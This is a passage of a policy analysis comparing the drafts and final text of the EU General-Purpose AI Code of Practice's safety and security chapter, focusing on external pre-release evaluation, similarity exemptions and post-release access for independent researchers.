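# How the safety and security rules of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI changed from the first draft to the final text

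## What the Code is, how it was drafted, and how to judge a change

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It sets out how they can meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, after three drafts. The chapters on transparency and copyright concern every provider, meaning any company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market. The chapter on safety and security concerns only the few providers with the most capable models. In the rest of this report, "the Code" mostly means this chapter, which is the contested one. During the drafting, *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory,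 argued that large technology companies had already weakened the Code. Whether that was right depends on what each version would have required, of whom and when.

### The duties in the AI Act

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The heaviest of those rules concern models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market at any given time. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must:

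- evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
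- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection.

A serious incident is one in which AI directly or indirectly causes a death, a failure of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The list is only a few sentences long and leaves much open. It does not require a provider to let outsiders test a model, to publish anything, or to assess any specific named risk. It also does not set a number of days for reporting an incident. Most of the provisions that people fought over during the drafting of the Code deal with matters the list leaves open.

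Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

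The European Commission's questions and answers on the final text explain that high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, a harm that much weaker models can cause equally well is not a systemic risk, however serious it is. The independent experts who drafted the safety chapter leaned towards this reading. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They had assumed throughout that between 5 and 15 providers would fall under the chapter, and they warned that the 10^25 threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. However, the definition also mentions fundamental rights, and a reading that starts from its list of harms includes a wider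 set of risks.

### What signing the Code gives a provider

Article 56 of the EU AI Act is the legal basis for the Code and requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice. A code should cover at least the duties in Article 53, which apply to all general-purpose models, and those in Article 55. Its measures should be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. It should contain commitments or measures, with key performance indicators "as appropriate", so the drafters were free to drop the indicators, as they did in the third draft. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write its own common rules.

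On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued its opinion that the Code covers Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Board, which represents the member states, also confirmed that the Code was adequate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since given the assessment of codes to the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by legal act and give it "general validity" across the Union, but left Article 55 unchanged.

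A signatory (a provider that has signed the Code) could in principle carry out every measure and still be in breach of Article 55 of the Act. All four texts state that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Under Article 55(2), a company that meets a harmonised standard, which is a formal European technical standard written at the Commission's request, is presumed to conform with the obligations the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, a company may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, but following the code does not create the same presumption.

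Signing does make dealing with the regulator easier. The European Commission (2025) has committed to focusing its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. Providers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with those in the Code (a gap analysis), and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A provider that refuses to sign may therefore still end up measuring itself against the Code, which gives the Code's wording some weight for non-signatories too.

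A provider can sign only some chapters of the Code. xAI, for example, signed only the safety and security chapter. Any signatory can withdraw at any time, and if the AI Office updates the Code, signatories choose whether to sign the new version.

### Who wrote it, and who could talk to them

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs and divided the work among four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three, led by three chairs and six vice-chairs, produced what became the safety and security chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio the group on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the group on governance. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs wrote that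 they were selected for expertise, experience and independence, "including absence of financial interests", and for a balance of gender and geography.

The second draft came only five weeks after the first, and written comments on the first were still arriving for two of those weeks.

| Text | Published | Part on models with systemic risk | Written submissions feeding into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 17 measures | 427, to an opening consultation |
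| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 19 commitments | 354, on the first draft |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 16 commitments | 336, on the second draft |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 10 commitments | more than 1,600 over the whole process |

The three separate counts add up to 1,117, so close to 500 further submissions presumably came in during the last round.

The falling number of commitments is weak evidence that the rules became less strict, because the drafters kept reorganising the text. For example, evidence collection and risk analysis were two commitments in the second draft, while in the final text gathering information and running model evaluations are steps within risk analysis. The second draft also had commitments on external risk assessment and whistleblowing protections, and neither is among the ten commitments listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.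 A duty whose heading disappeared may have been deleted, or it may have moved into a measure or an appendix, so each case has to be checked in the text below the headings.

More than 1,400 people took part in the process at some point. They could join working groups, speak in online meetings and comment in writing. In its call for participants, the European Commission (2024) called providers "the main addressees of the Code" and promised them dedicated workshops with the chairs in each drafting round, with minutes for all other participants. The chairs also met representatives of the member states and presented their work to a group of members of the European Parliament. For the last round, the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society organisations and for companies that build on other firms' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code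 of Practice published* (2025).

Corporate Europe Observatory and a German group, LobbyControl, concluded from interviews and lobby papers that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages", as Euronews (2025) reported. Both are campaign groups with a settled view of corporate lobbying, but the core of their complaint is hardly in dispute, since the Commission itself had announced the provider workshops months in advance. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, made the more serious allegation that leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text near the end of the process. If this is accurate, it matters most for the changes between the third draft and the final text, because no public round of comments followed them. In June 2025 the two campaign groups also complained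 to the European Ombudswoman about conflicts of interest in the drafting, as Table.Media reported in *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

The Code missed the 2 May 2025 deadline set by Article 56. Newman (2025), in *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July*, attributed the delay to efforts to align the Code with separate Commission guidelines and to win the support of major AI companies amid pressure from the US government. The AI Office instead said it wanted to "prioritise extended feedback cycles as requested by all stakeholders", as quoted in STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025). On 3 July, a Commission spokesperson told reporters that the end of 2025 was under consideration for putting the Code into effect, according to Cyprus Mail's *Thousands of businesses face wait for EU AI compliance guide* (2025). The final text came out a week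 later.

Almost everyone with a stake in the Code pressed for changes. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, and the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code. Civil society groups objected to what they saw as a downgrading of fundamental rights, and members of the European Parliament urged the Commission not to let the Code weaken the Act. The timing of an edit is not enough to establish which of these pressures led to it.

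### A test for each change

Two versions of a rule can differ in every sentence and still demand the same thing. They can also differ by a single word that lets half the models out. Five questions bring such differences to the surface:

1. Whom does the provision bind?
2. What triggers the duty?
3. What must the provider do?
4. Who sees the result?
5. What exempts a provider?

For example, the final text's cybersecurity commitment binds every signatory that provides a model with systemic risk. It applies throughout the model's lifecycle, until the signatory deletes the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) or makes them available for public download. The signatory must protect the model and its physical infrastructure well enough to keep the risks from theft and unauthorised access acceptable. It describes these measures to the AI Office in its Model Report, which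 covers the model's risks and safeguards. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can already download.

With both versions of a provision laid out like this, comparing them is mostly mechanical. A change reduces protection if it stops covering some model or event, or requires less for one that is still covered. It strengthens protection if it covers a new model or event, or requires more for one that was already covered. If every case comes out the same under both versions, the change only clarifies the text.

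If an earlier version of the cybersecurity commitment had lacked the exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one, adding it would be a reduction, because some models would lose a safeguard. The change might still be sensible, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. Calling it a reduction describes only its effect on coverage, and whether the loss matters is a separate question.

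A single edit can also tighten a rule in one way and loosen it in another, for example by extending a duty to all models but exempting small companies from it. Both effects then need recording, because combining them into one overall judgment would require deciding how much each one matters, and people who disagree about the Code tend to disagree about that.

The drafters' reasons don't affect the classification either. The Commission holds that the Code creates no obligations beyond the Act, and the chairs wrote of "challenging legal constraints" on their work, so some proposals may have been dropped because the Act could not support them. Dropping them still counts as a reduction here because the Code then covers fewer cases, but a critic who blames lobbying would first have to address the legal explanation.

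Vague wording is harder to handle. If a provider must act "as appropriate", it may be impossible to tell whether a given case was ever covered. A recital in the final text partly remedies this. Under it, signatories accept that all commitments "shall be interpreted in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks", which favours coverage in doubtful cases but does not guarantee it.

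### Two cautions about the baseline

Comparisons with the first draft can mislead because the chairs deliberately left it thin. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they called it "light in detail" because they wanted broad agreement on structure and principles first, had not had time to develop detailed proposals, and meant to settle the details last. They included open questions throughout the text and warned that they might add, remove or modify measures. A sweeping sentence in such a draft can sound stronger than a later rule with a trigger, a deadline and a named recipient, yet leave a provider free to do very little.

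The chairs described the second draft as a "work-in-progress" and pointed out that a passage might be unchanged from the first draft only because they had not got to it yet. An unchanged provision is therefore poor evidence that the drafters had considered it and decided to keep it. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that the text still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version.

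The other caution is that no draft was ever binding, so when a safeguard was dropped between March and July 2025, nobody in Europe lost a protection that was in force. The Act sets the legal minimum, and its four duties apply to both signatories and non-signatories. All three drafts also included a recital that the absence of a specific measure from the Code does not absolve a provider of responsibility for systemic risks.

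How far that floor can be relied on depends on the AI Office. Article 55 is general, and the Commission has committed to focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. A safeguard dropped from the Code therefore still applies to signatories only to the extent that officials are willing to read it into phrases like "reflecting the state of the art" and to enforce that reading against a company that has done everything the Code requires.

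## External evaluation before a model is released

A provider that tests its own model has an interest in a good result, and its staff may know too little about a field such as virology to interpret the results. External evaluation addresses both problems by having a qualified outside tester examine the model, ideally before release. Article 55 of the AI Act does not require this. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", which leaves open who does the testing. The Code's drafters had to decide how much external evaluation to ask for, and they changed the provisions in every round of drafting.

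### The first draft: a general duty without criteria

The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, had the broadest wording on external evaluation. Under Sub-Measure 17.1, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk. The testers could include the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators", and could also review some of the provider's evidence. Sub-Measure 10.3 added that qualified third parties would validate key results, especially for the most severe risks. Evaluators would get enough time, computing budget and model access to do their work properly. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted that the Act itself did not provide for such external audits.

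Sub-Measure 17.1 listed no exemptions, so its text covered every model in the class. But it did not define "sufficient" or set criteria for the testers. A provider could have claimed that a week of work by a hired consultant was sufficient, and the AI Office would have struggled to prove otherwise.

The drafters were still undecided about external evaluation. Measure 17, which introduced the duty, called for independent assessment only "as appropriate, especially for high severity tiers". In the open questions below it, they asked when assessment before deployment would be appropriate, when it would be "counterproductive or unnecessary", and who should count as an appropriate evaluator given "the current immaturity of the industry". A recital already contained the idea behind the later exemptions: there is less need for comprehensive measures if a new model will probably have the same high-impact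 capabilities as models that companies have already deployed safely.

### The second draft: two triggers

In December 2024 the drafters replaced the general duty with a conditional one. Measure 16.1 of the second draft, also published by the European Commission, worked risk by risk, and a decision tree showed when a signatory would have to bring in an outsider. The provider needed an external evaluator (in this draft, an "external assessor") for a given systemic risk if either of these conditions held:

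- It could not provide sufficient evidence that the model posed no additional risk beyond that of models with systemic risk already on the EU market.
- It lacked the in-house expertise or information to assess the risk, for example because the assessment required sensitive national security information.

A provider needed external assessment if it could not show that its model added no risk or if its safety team was weak. Either condition was enough, so a good team did not exempt a provider by itself, and neither did an unremarkable model. Missing evidence led to external assessment, so in that sense the provider bore the burden of proof.

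The draft was loose about what evidence could show that a model added no risk. Similarity to a model already on the EU market would suffice, and the draft defined similarity strictly. The two models' architecture, training process, data, computing power, capabilities, deployment context and safeguards all had to match so closely that most AI safety researchers would expect "a very similar risk profile". A provider in doubt could ask the AI Office. However, similarity was only one kind of evidence the draft allowed, and it set no standard for the others. It also did not require that anyone had assessed the comparison model or that the provider had inside knowledge of it, so a company could try to argue from a rival's model and whatever the rival had published about it.

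If a provider searched in good faith and found no qualified evaluator, it could rely on its internal assessment and justify this in its Model Report. A provider that needed an outside evaluator because its own staff lacked the expertise to assess the risk could therefore end up relying on those staff anyway.

The second draft was the first with criteria for evaluators. Apart from the AI Office and other bodies that the AI Office recognised, an evaluator needed:

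- significant expertise in the risk in question;
- technical skill and experience in evaluating models, where relevant;
- information security suited to the access it received;
- sufficient independence from the provider, with safeguards such as contract terms protecting its impartiality and a conflict-of-interest policy.

Providers had to justify their choice of evaluator unless the AI Office had recognised that evaluator. Evaluators could report their results independently, and providers had to guarantee that they would not retaliate, for instance by restricting access to the model.

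The drafters said that some stakeholders wanted stricter requirements than in the first draft, while others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Providers in particular argued that there were still few qualified evaluators and that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared "a de facto pre-approval regime", in which no model could go on sale until an outsider had cleared it. In response, the drafters specified when assessment was necessary, which they considered in line with Recital 114. They also left open the possibility of using evaluators based outside the EU, which enlarged the pool.

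The shortage of evaluators was a real problem, but the second draft gave little basis for fearing an approval regime. Evaluators' results went into the Model Report, which was not due until deployment, and a provider that disagreed with their conclusions only had to record its disagreement. Neither the second draft nor the final text lets evaluators veto a release. The final text requires the provider to describe whether and how outside input informed its decision, but not to follow that input.

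### The third draft: external assessment by default

The third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, reversed the default by requiring external assessment unless an exemption applied. Measure II.11.1 required signatories, from 2 November 2025, to put every model with systemic risk through a risk assessment, including model evaluations, before making it available on the market. The assessment had to be "undertaken by independent external assessors, for all systemic risks identified".

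One exemption covered a "safely derived model", a category for models derived from another model that already counted as safe. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the draft from the company that hosts a large share of the world's open models, welcomed the separate treatment of derived models because it avoided duplicate work. The other exemption covered a model that was "similarly safe as or safer than" another model with systemic risk. The other model, the reference, had to meet four conditions:

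- It was already on the market.
- It had gone through the Code's risk management process and met its provider's criteria for acceptable risk, or it had reached the market before 2 May 2025.
- Nobody had shown it to have material safety or security flaws, for example through serious incidents that remained unmitigated.
- It was "sufficiently transparent to the Signatory", which the draft assumed for the signatory's own models and for fully open-source ones.

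The new model then had to meet four conditions when compared with the reference. The provider had to foresee no new or different way for it to cause systemic harm, and its scores on state-of-the-art tests had to be "all lower or equal". It could have no additional capabilities, modalities (kinds of input and output, such as sound) or affordances (things it can do in its environment, such as operate a browser), and there could be no other reason to think it posed a greater risk. The provider also had to ensure that the people making this comparison met the draft's qualification standards for evaluation teams.

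This was much more specific than "sufficient evidence". Providers could hardly use a rival's closed model as the reference any more, because they would not know enough about it. This made the rule stricter for most new models. A lack of in-house expertise was no longer a separate trigger, but it still counted because a provider without qualified staff could not meet the similarity test.

The third draft required providers to use "best efforts" to find an evaluator, for example by starting early and publishing a call for at least two weeks. If they found nobody qualified, they had to take the additional risk and uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model's risks were acceptable. The second draft had required only an explanation. With this change, a failed search could affect whether a model was released, at least if its risks were already close to the limit.

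The drafters made concessions to industry. They introduced the grace period until November 2025 because stakeholders still thought there were too few evaluators. They confirmed that a provider could turn down an evaluator who would not protect its trade secrets, even if that left the provider without an evaluator. After complaints that the second draft had named the AI Office as a possible assessor, they stressed that signatories could choose any assessor who met the criteria.

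Some tech industry bodies called the external risk assessments "burdensome", according to *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*, a briefing on the draft by the law firm Slaughter and May. Another proposal would have made external assessment optional and encouraged it only if a model posed additional risks, its provider lacked expertise and a qualified assessor was available. A provider with competent staff would therefore not have been encouraged to bring in an outside assessor, whatever its model could do. The final text did not adopt this proposal.

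### The final text: Appendix 3.5

For the final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, moved the duty out of the list of commitments and into Appendix 3.5. It is less prominent there but no less binding, because Measure 3.2 requires signatories to evaluate their models as Appendix 3 specifies. "In addition to internal model evaluations", they must ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators also evaluate the model, unless one of two exemptions applies:

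- The model is a similarly safe or safer model with regard to the systemic risk in question.
- The signatory has failed to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying the evaluators it identified. It must then take the additional uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The third draft, published in March, required outside evaluators to carry out "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations". The final text, published in July, requires them to carry out only the evaluations. They still test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold up under attack, but the provider alone can now work out how the model might lead to a catastrophe and estimate how probable and severe that would be. This reduces protection, because a test result means little without a judgement of what it implies.

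The final text is stricter on timing because it removes the grace period. It also makes external evaluation part of the full risk assessment, which a provider must carry out before release and again later if, for example, it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The provider may therefore have to arrange external evaluation a second time, although it need not repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The final text also drops the separate exemption from external evaluation for safely derived models, so a derived model has to pass the similarity test like any other.

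The rules on searching for an evaluator became stricter in one way and looser in another. The suggested public call grew from two weeks to 20 business days (about four weeks), though both figures are only examples. The third draft covered providers that "fail to identify" a qualified assessor, whereas the final text covers those that "fail to appoint" one. This looser wording could cover a provider that finds a suitable evaluator but cannot agree on a price or start date. The AI Office would have to decide whether that should count as a failed search, and it can point to the recital on interpreting the Code in light of its purpose.

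#### Who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator

Samwald and colleagues kept the requirements of expertise, experience in model evaluation, information security and, where relevant, a promise of confidentiality. They dropped the alternative of recognition by the AI Office, so every evaluator has to meet the criteria. As examples of suitable qualifications for evaluation teams, internal or external, they list:

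- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field.

In the third draft, several members of each team had to meet at least one such standard. In the final text, the list of standards is only "indicative", which gives providers more freedom to choose an evaluator.

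The rule on independence became stricter in the final text. The second draft required "sufficient levels of independence". The third kept the word "independent" but did not list independence among the selection criteria in Measure II.11.1. The final glossary defines an independent external party as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The party must also be free from the signatory's control in reaching its conclusions. Financial dependence presumably means relying on the provider's money to stay in business, because hardly any commercial evaluator could qualify if the term covered every fee. The glossary gives no threshold, and in a small market an evaluator may well earn much of its income from two or three large developers.

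Evaluators must also receive adequate resources, including a computing budget, engineering support and, as appropriate, access to the model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards. According to the appendix, at least 20 business days of evaluation time is appropriate for most risks and methods. The provider may not store or analyse test inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission. This prevents a company from learning the test questions and training its next model on them. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for support but are not exempt.

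#### What the provider has to justify

If no external evaluator took part, Measure 7.4 requires the provider to explain in its Model Report how it met the conditions for one of the exemptions. If one did, the provider must explain its choice and include any available report from the evaluator, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluator keeps control over publishing its findings.

The wording of Measure 7.4 leaves a small gap, because the duty to justify applies if "no independent external evaluator was involved" in the evaluations. Suppose a company has outsiders test its model for hacking skills but finds nobody to test it for biological risks. Read literally, Measure 7.4 does not require the company to justify the missing biological tests, because an external evaluator was involved in the hacking tests. If the company skipped outside biological tests because its model is similar to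 another, rather than because it found no evaluator, Measure 7.3 still requires a justification.

### How the similarity rule works

Appendix 2 of the final text defines a "similarly safe or safer model". This status lightens a provider's duties on external evaluation, publication, reporting and researchers' access, and its effect on external evaluation is the most contested. The provider applies the definition separately to each systemic risk, in four steps.

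A reference model must be a model with systemic risk. It must either have completed the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have reached the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025. The provider must also have "sufficient visibility" into the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. A provider is assumed to have this for its own models, and for any other model if it has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. There must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

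The clause on older models means that a reference model may never have gone through the Code's process or had an external evaluation. The third draft had a similar clause with a cut-off of 2 May 2025, and the final text extended it to cover another ten weeks of releases. The clause was a practical choice, because without it no model could have served as a reference on the first day. It also becomes less useful for frontier models with each generation, since a model that is clearly more capable than every model released before July 2025 cannot use any of them as its reference.

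**2. Comparing the two models.** After identifying the new model's risks, the provider must not reasonably foresee any scenario in which it causes the harm in question that is "materially different" from those for the reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark (a standard test with a score), within a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks can be "light-weight", but they must be at least state of the art. The provider must run them under the Code's rules for model evaluations, which require a serious attempt to bring out everything the model can do, so that poor prompting doesn't produce a low score. There must also be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

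**3. The provider must add a safety margin** to allow for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. Suppose the reference model scores 60% on a test of virology knowledge and the new model scores 59%, with an error of about three percentage points on each score. The new model's true score may be the higher one, so the one-point gap is weak evidence that it is less capable. The appendix requires a "sufficiently wide" margin and lets providers disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in risk, but it gives no number for either.

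The provider must keep checking that the reference model still qualifies. If it no longer does, for instance because an incident shows that its risks were not acceptable after all, the provider has six months to find another reference model or carry out everything it skipped, including the external evaluation. The newer model can stay on the market in the meantime, unless its own risks turn out to be unacceptable, in which case the provider must deal with them under the general rules.

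If a model that skipped external evaluation because it was similar to an earlier model could become the reference for the next one, small gains might add up. After five successive upgrades that each gained two points on a test, the fifth model would score ten points above the original, and nobody outside the company would have tested any of the five. A reference model must have completed "the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process" or be old enough to qualify without it. Appendix 2 describes the duties that a similar model skips as "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process. This suggests that such a model has not completed the process and cannot be a reference, so every upgrade has to be compared with the original. But the appendix does not explicitly rule out using a similar model as a reference, and a provider could argue that it completed every part that applied to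 it.

Compared with the third draft, the test became easier to pass in several ways:

| | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | None that are new or different | None that are materially different |
| Test scores | All lower or equal | All lower or equal, but minor gains without a material increase in risk don't count |
| New modalities, capabilities or affordances | None | Allowed if no material increase in risk is foreseeable |
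| Uncertainty | No specific rule in the similarity test | Sufficiently wide safety margin |
| Reference model loses its status | No specific rule in the similarity test | Six months to replace it or do the skipped work |

An upgrade that adds voice input would have failed the test under the third draft because it adds a modality. Under the final text, it passes as long as voice input does not foreseeably make the risk in question materially worse. This is sensible if the provider judges the risk correctly, but it replaces a clear rule with the provider's judgement.

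### Three invented models under the four texts

Consider three models that are about to go on sale in the EU. All three providers are signatories, and qualified evaluators are available.

The "biology model" is a new frontier model that is much better than any model on the market at helping with laboratory work on dangerous viruses. It otherwise resembles its provider's previous model, which has completed the Code's process.

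The "upgrade" is a slightly faster version of a model that its provider has sold since early 2025. It has no new functions and scores no higher than its predecessor on any relevant test.

The "newcomer" is the first model from a young company. It performs about as well as several closed models from larger rivals. The company employs experienced safety researchers and says they can do all the testing themselves.

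| Is an external evaluation due? | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology model | Yes, extent unclear | Yes, for biological risk | Yes, for all identified risks | Yes, for biological risk |
| Upgrade | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Newcomer | Yes, extent unclear | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |

The biology model needs an external evaluation under all four texts, but the scope varies. The third draft applied the exemption to the model as a whole, so a single new danger meant that external evaluators had to assess every identified risk. The final text applies the exemption to each risk separately, so the provider can skip external tests for hacking, for example, if the model is no better at it than its predecessor. This saves money and evaluators' time, but it also means that external evaluators will mainly test areas where the provider already expects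 a problem.

For the upgrade, only the first draft is unclear. "Sufficient" testing might have meant little or no testing for a nearly unchanged model, and the recital on models resembling safe ones supported that reading. Under the three later texts, the provider can rely on the predecessor, assuming its staff are competent to compare the two models.

The newcomer's result changes the most. Under the second draft, having good staff would not have exempted the company from external evaluation, but it could have argued that its model added no risk beyond the rival models on sale. If the AI Office had accepted its evidence, no outsider would have tested the model. From the third draft on, that argument fails because the company cannot inspect its rivals' models. It would need a reference model that has systemic risk, is at least as capable as its own, and is one it knows thoroughly, such as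 a leading open model. Without one, it must bring in an external evaluator, however good its own researchers are.

### How far can a provider exempt itself?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies the social effects of AI, thought the safeguards in the third draft were "considerably diluted" compared with the first. But it welcomed the changes to external assessment since the second draft, saying they "make it harder for providers to self-exclude". WITNESS, a human rights organisation, thought the exemptions in the third draft were wide.

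The institute was right about the change from the second draft, as the newcomer's case shows. The later draft replaced an undefined standard of evidence with conditions that an outsider could check one by one, and it removed the option of basing an argument on a rival's closed model.

WITNESS's criticism is weaker for the most capable models. Under the third draft, a model with a single higher score or one additional capability did not count as similar to its reference model, so a real advance at the frontier could hardly qualify for an exemption. The exemptions were broad for models behind the frontier, including upgrades, derived models and models resembling an open one. A reference model from before May 2025 did not need to have been independently tested, so a whole family of models could go without an independent test. How much this matters depends on whether danger comes mainly from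 new capabilities or also from more people having access to known ones. The drafters' approach fits the first view better.

The criticism applies more strongly to the final text, where "materially" and "minor" have replaced some of the clear-cut criteria. The provider interprets these words itself. It also picks the reference model, selects and runs the benchmarks, sets the safety margin and decides whether it has passed, and no one else has to approve the result before release. The AI Office receives the justification in the Model Report, normally by the day the model is placed on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days later. It must then state in an interim report whether external evaluators informed the decision to release, but it need not justify their absence there.

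A provider therefore cannot exempt itself by declaring its own staff good enough, as the industry proposal would have allowed. It needs a suitable reference model or a failed search for evaluators, and it must be able to defend either one to the AI Office afterwards. The failed search is the weaker safeguard for frontier models, because it can exempt even the biology model. The only built-in consequence is that the provider must allow for more uncertainty when it judges the risk, and the provider decides how much.

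## Outside researchers' access after release

A model can reach the market without any outside testing, for instance because its provider found no qualified evaluator. Even when outsiders test a model before release, they often have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. After release, many more researchers can take part, and they can take months. All four texts give outsiders some role at this stage, but they differ on what access a provider owes, who gets it and what researchers may do with their findings.

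### Why researchers asked for a safe harbour

Anyone can open an account with most AI companies and start testing, but a researcher who breaks the company's rules can lose the account or be sued. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, pointed out that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. A researcher who tries to make a model explain how to build a weapon breaks the same rule as a criminal who does so. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

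They reported that some researchers chose tamer topics than they should have, and that some shared their most sensitive findings only with close contacts. These effects are plausible, but the evidence comes from the researchers' own experience and informal discussions with colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would commit it not to suspend the researchers' accounts. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, universities or nonprofits could vouch for accounts, or companies could offer a proper appeal after a suspension. Longpre and colleagues did not consider the companies' own access programmes an adequate substitute, because a company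 that picks its testers can favour people who share its values or know its staff.

One co-author, Rishi Bommasani, later became a vice-chair for the Code, though in the group on transparency and copyright.

### From "as appropriate" to a research programme

Sub-Measure 17.2 of the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, required signatories to "enable meaningful independent testing" after deployment, "as appropriate". Doing so "could include" giving researchers sufficient access, resources and assurances of non-retaliation. These were only examples, so a provider could have offered none of them and argued that something else was appropriate. The drafters also asked for views on when research safe harbours would be suitable.

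Few respondents objected, so the drafters added detail. Measure 16.2 of the European Commission's second draft, from December 2024, required signatories to ensure "sufficient exploratory assessment by external assessors" after release. Providers of closed models would create a safe harbour regime, including "secure and non-restrictive access to deployed models". They could not restrict what assessors published if the assessors followed a responsible disclosure framework, meaning rules for warning the company first. If an assessor sent a provider a report on risks, the provider had to include it in its Model Report.

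The draft also proposed indicators for checking whether a provider had done this. They included:

- access within 30 days of a formal request, barring exceptional circumstances;
- a policy allowing assessors to publish after a 60-day notification period;
- bug bounties (rewards for people who find flaws), paid in money or computing power;
- a policy protecting good-faith assessors from legal or financial consequences.

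Microsoft (2025), in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected to having to give external evaluators time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request, as this version expected. It argued that these expectations "go far beyond the still-evolving norms", under which companies admit selected assessors subject to strict guidelines, with security and confidentiality restrictions. It wanted the Code to recognise approaches such as external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties instead. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economics ministry on 10 February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbying.

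Microsoft's objection to the wording was reasonable, because the draft never explained "non-restrictive", which could have meant no usage limits or no vetting of applicants. But the same sentence required the access to be secure and subject to rules of engagement and safeguards against misuse. The requirement also covered only deployed models, which paying customers could already use.

The drafters removed the phrase in the third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025. They explained that access through an API would be enough (an API lets outside software send requests to a model on the provider's servers), and that providers could set stricter criteria for more sensitive models. Measure II.11.2 required signatories to "facilitate exploratory independent external assessment" by "implementing a research program providing API access" to two kinds of model:

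- "models in the form they are made available on the market";
- "models without certain mitigations, such as helpful-only or base models".

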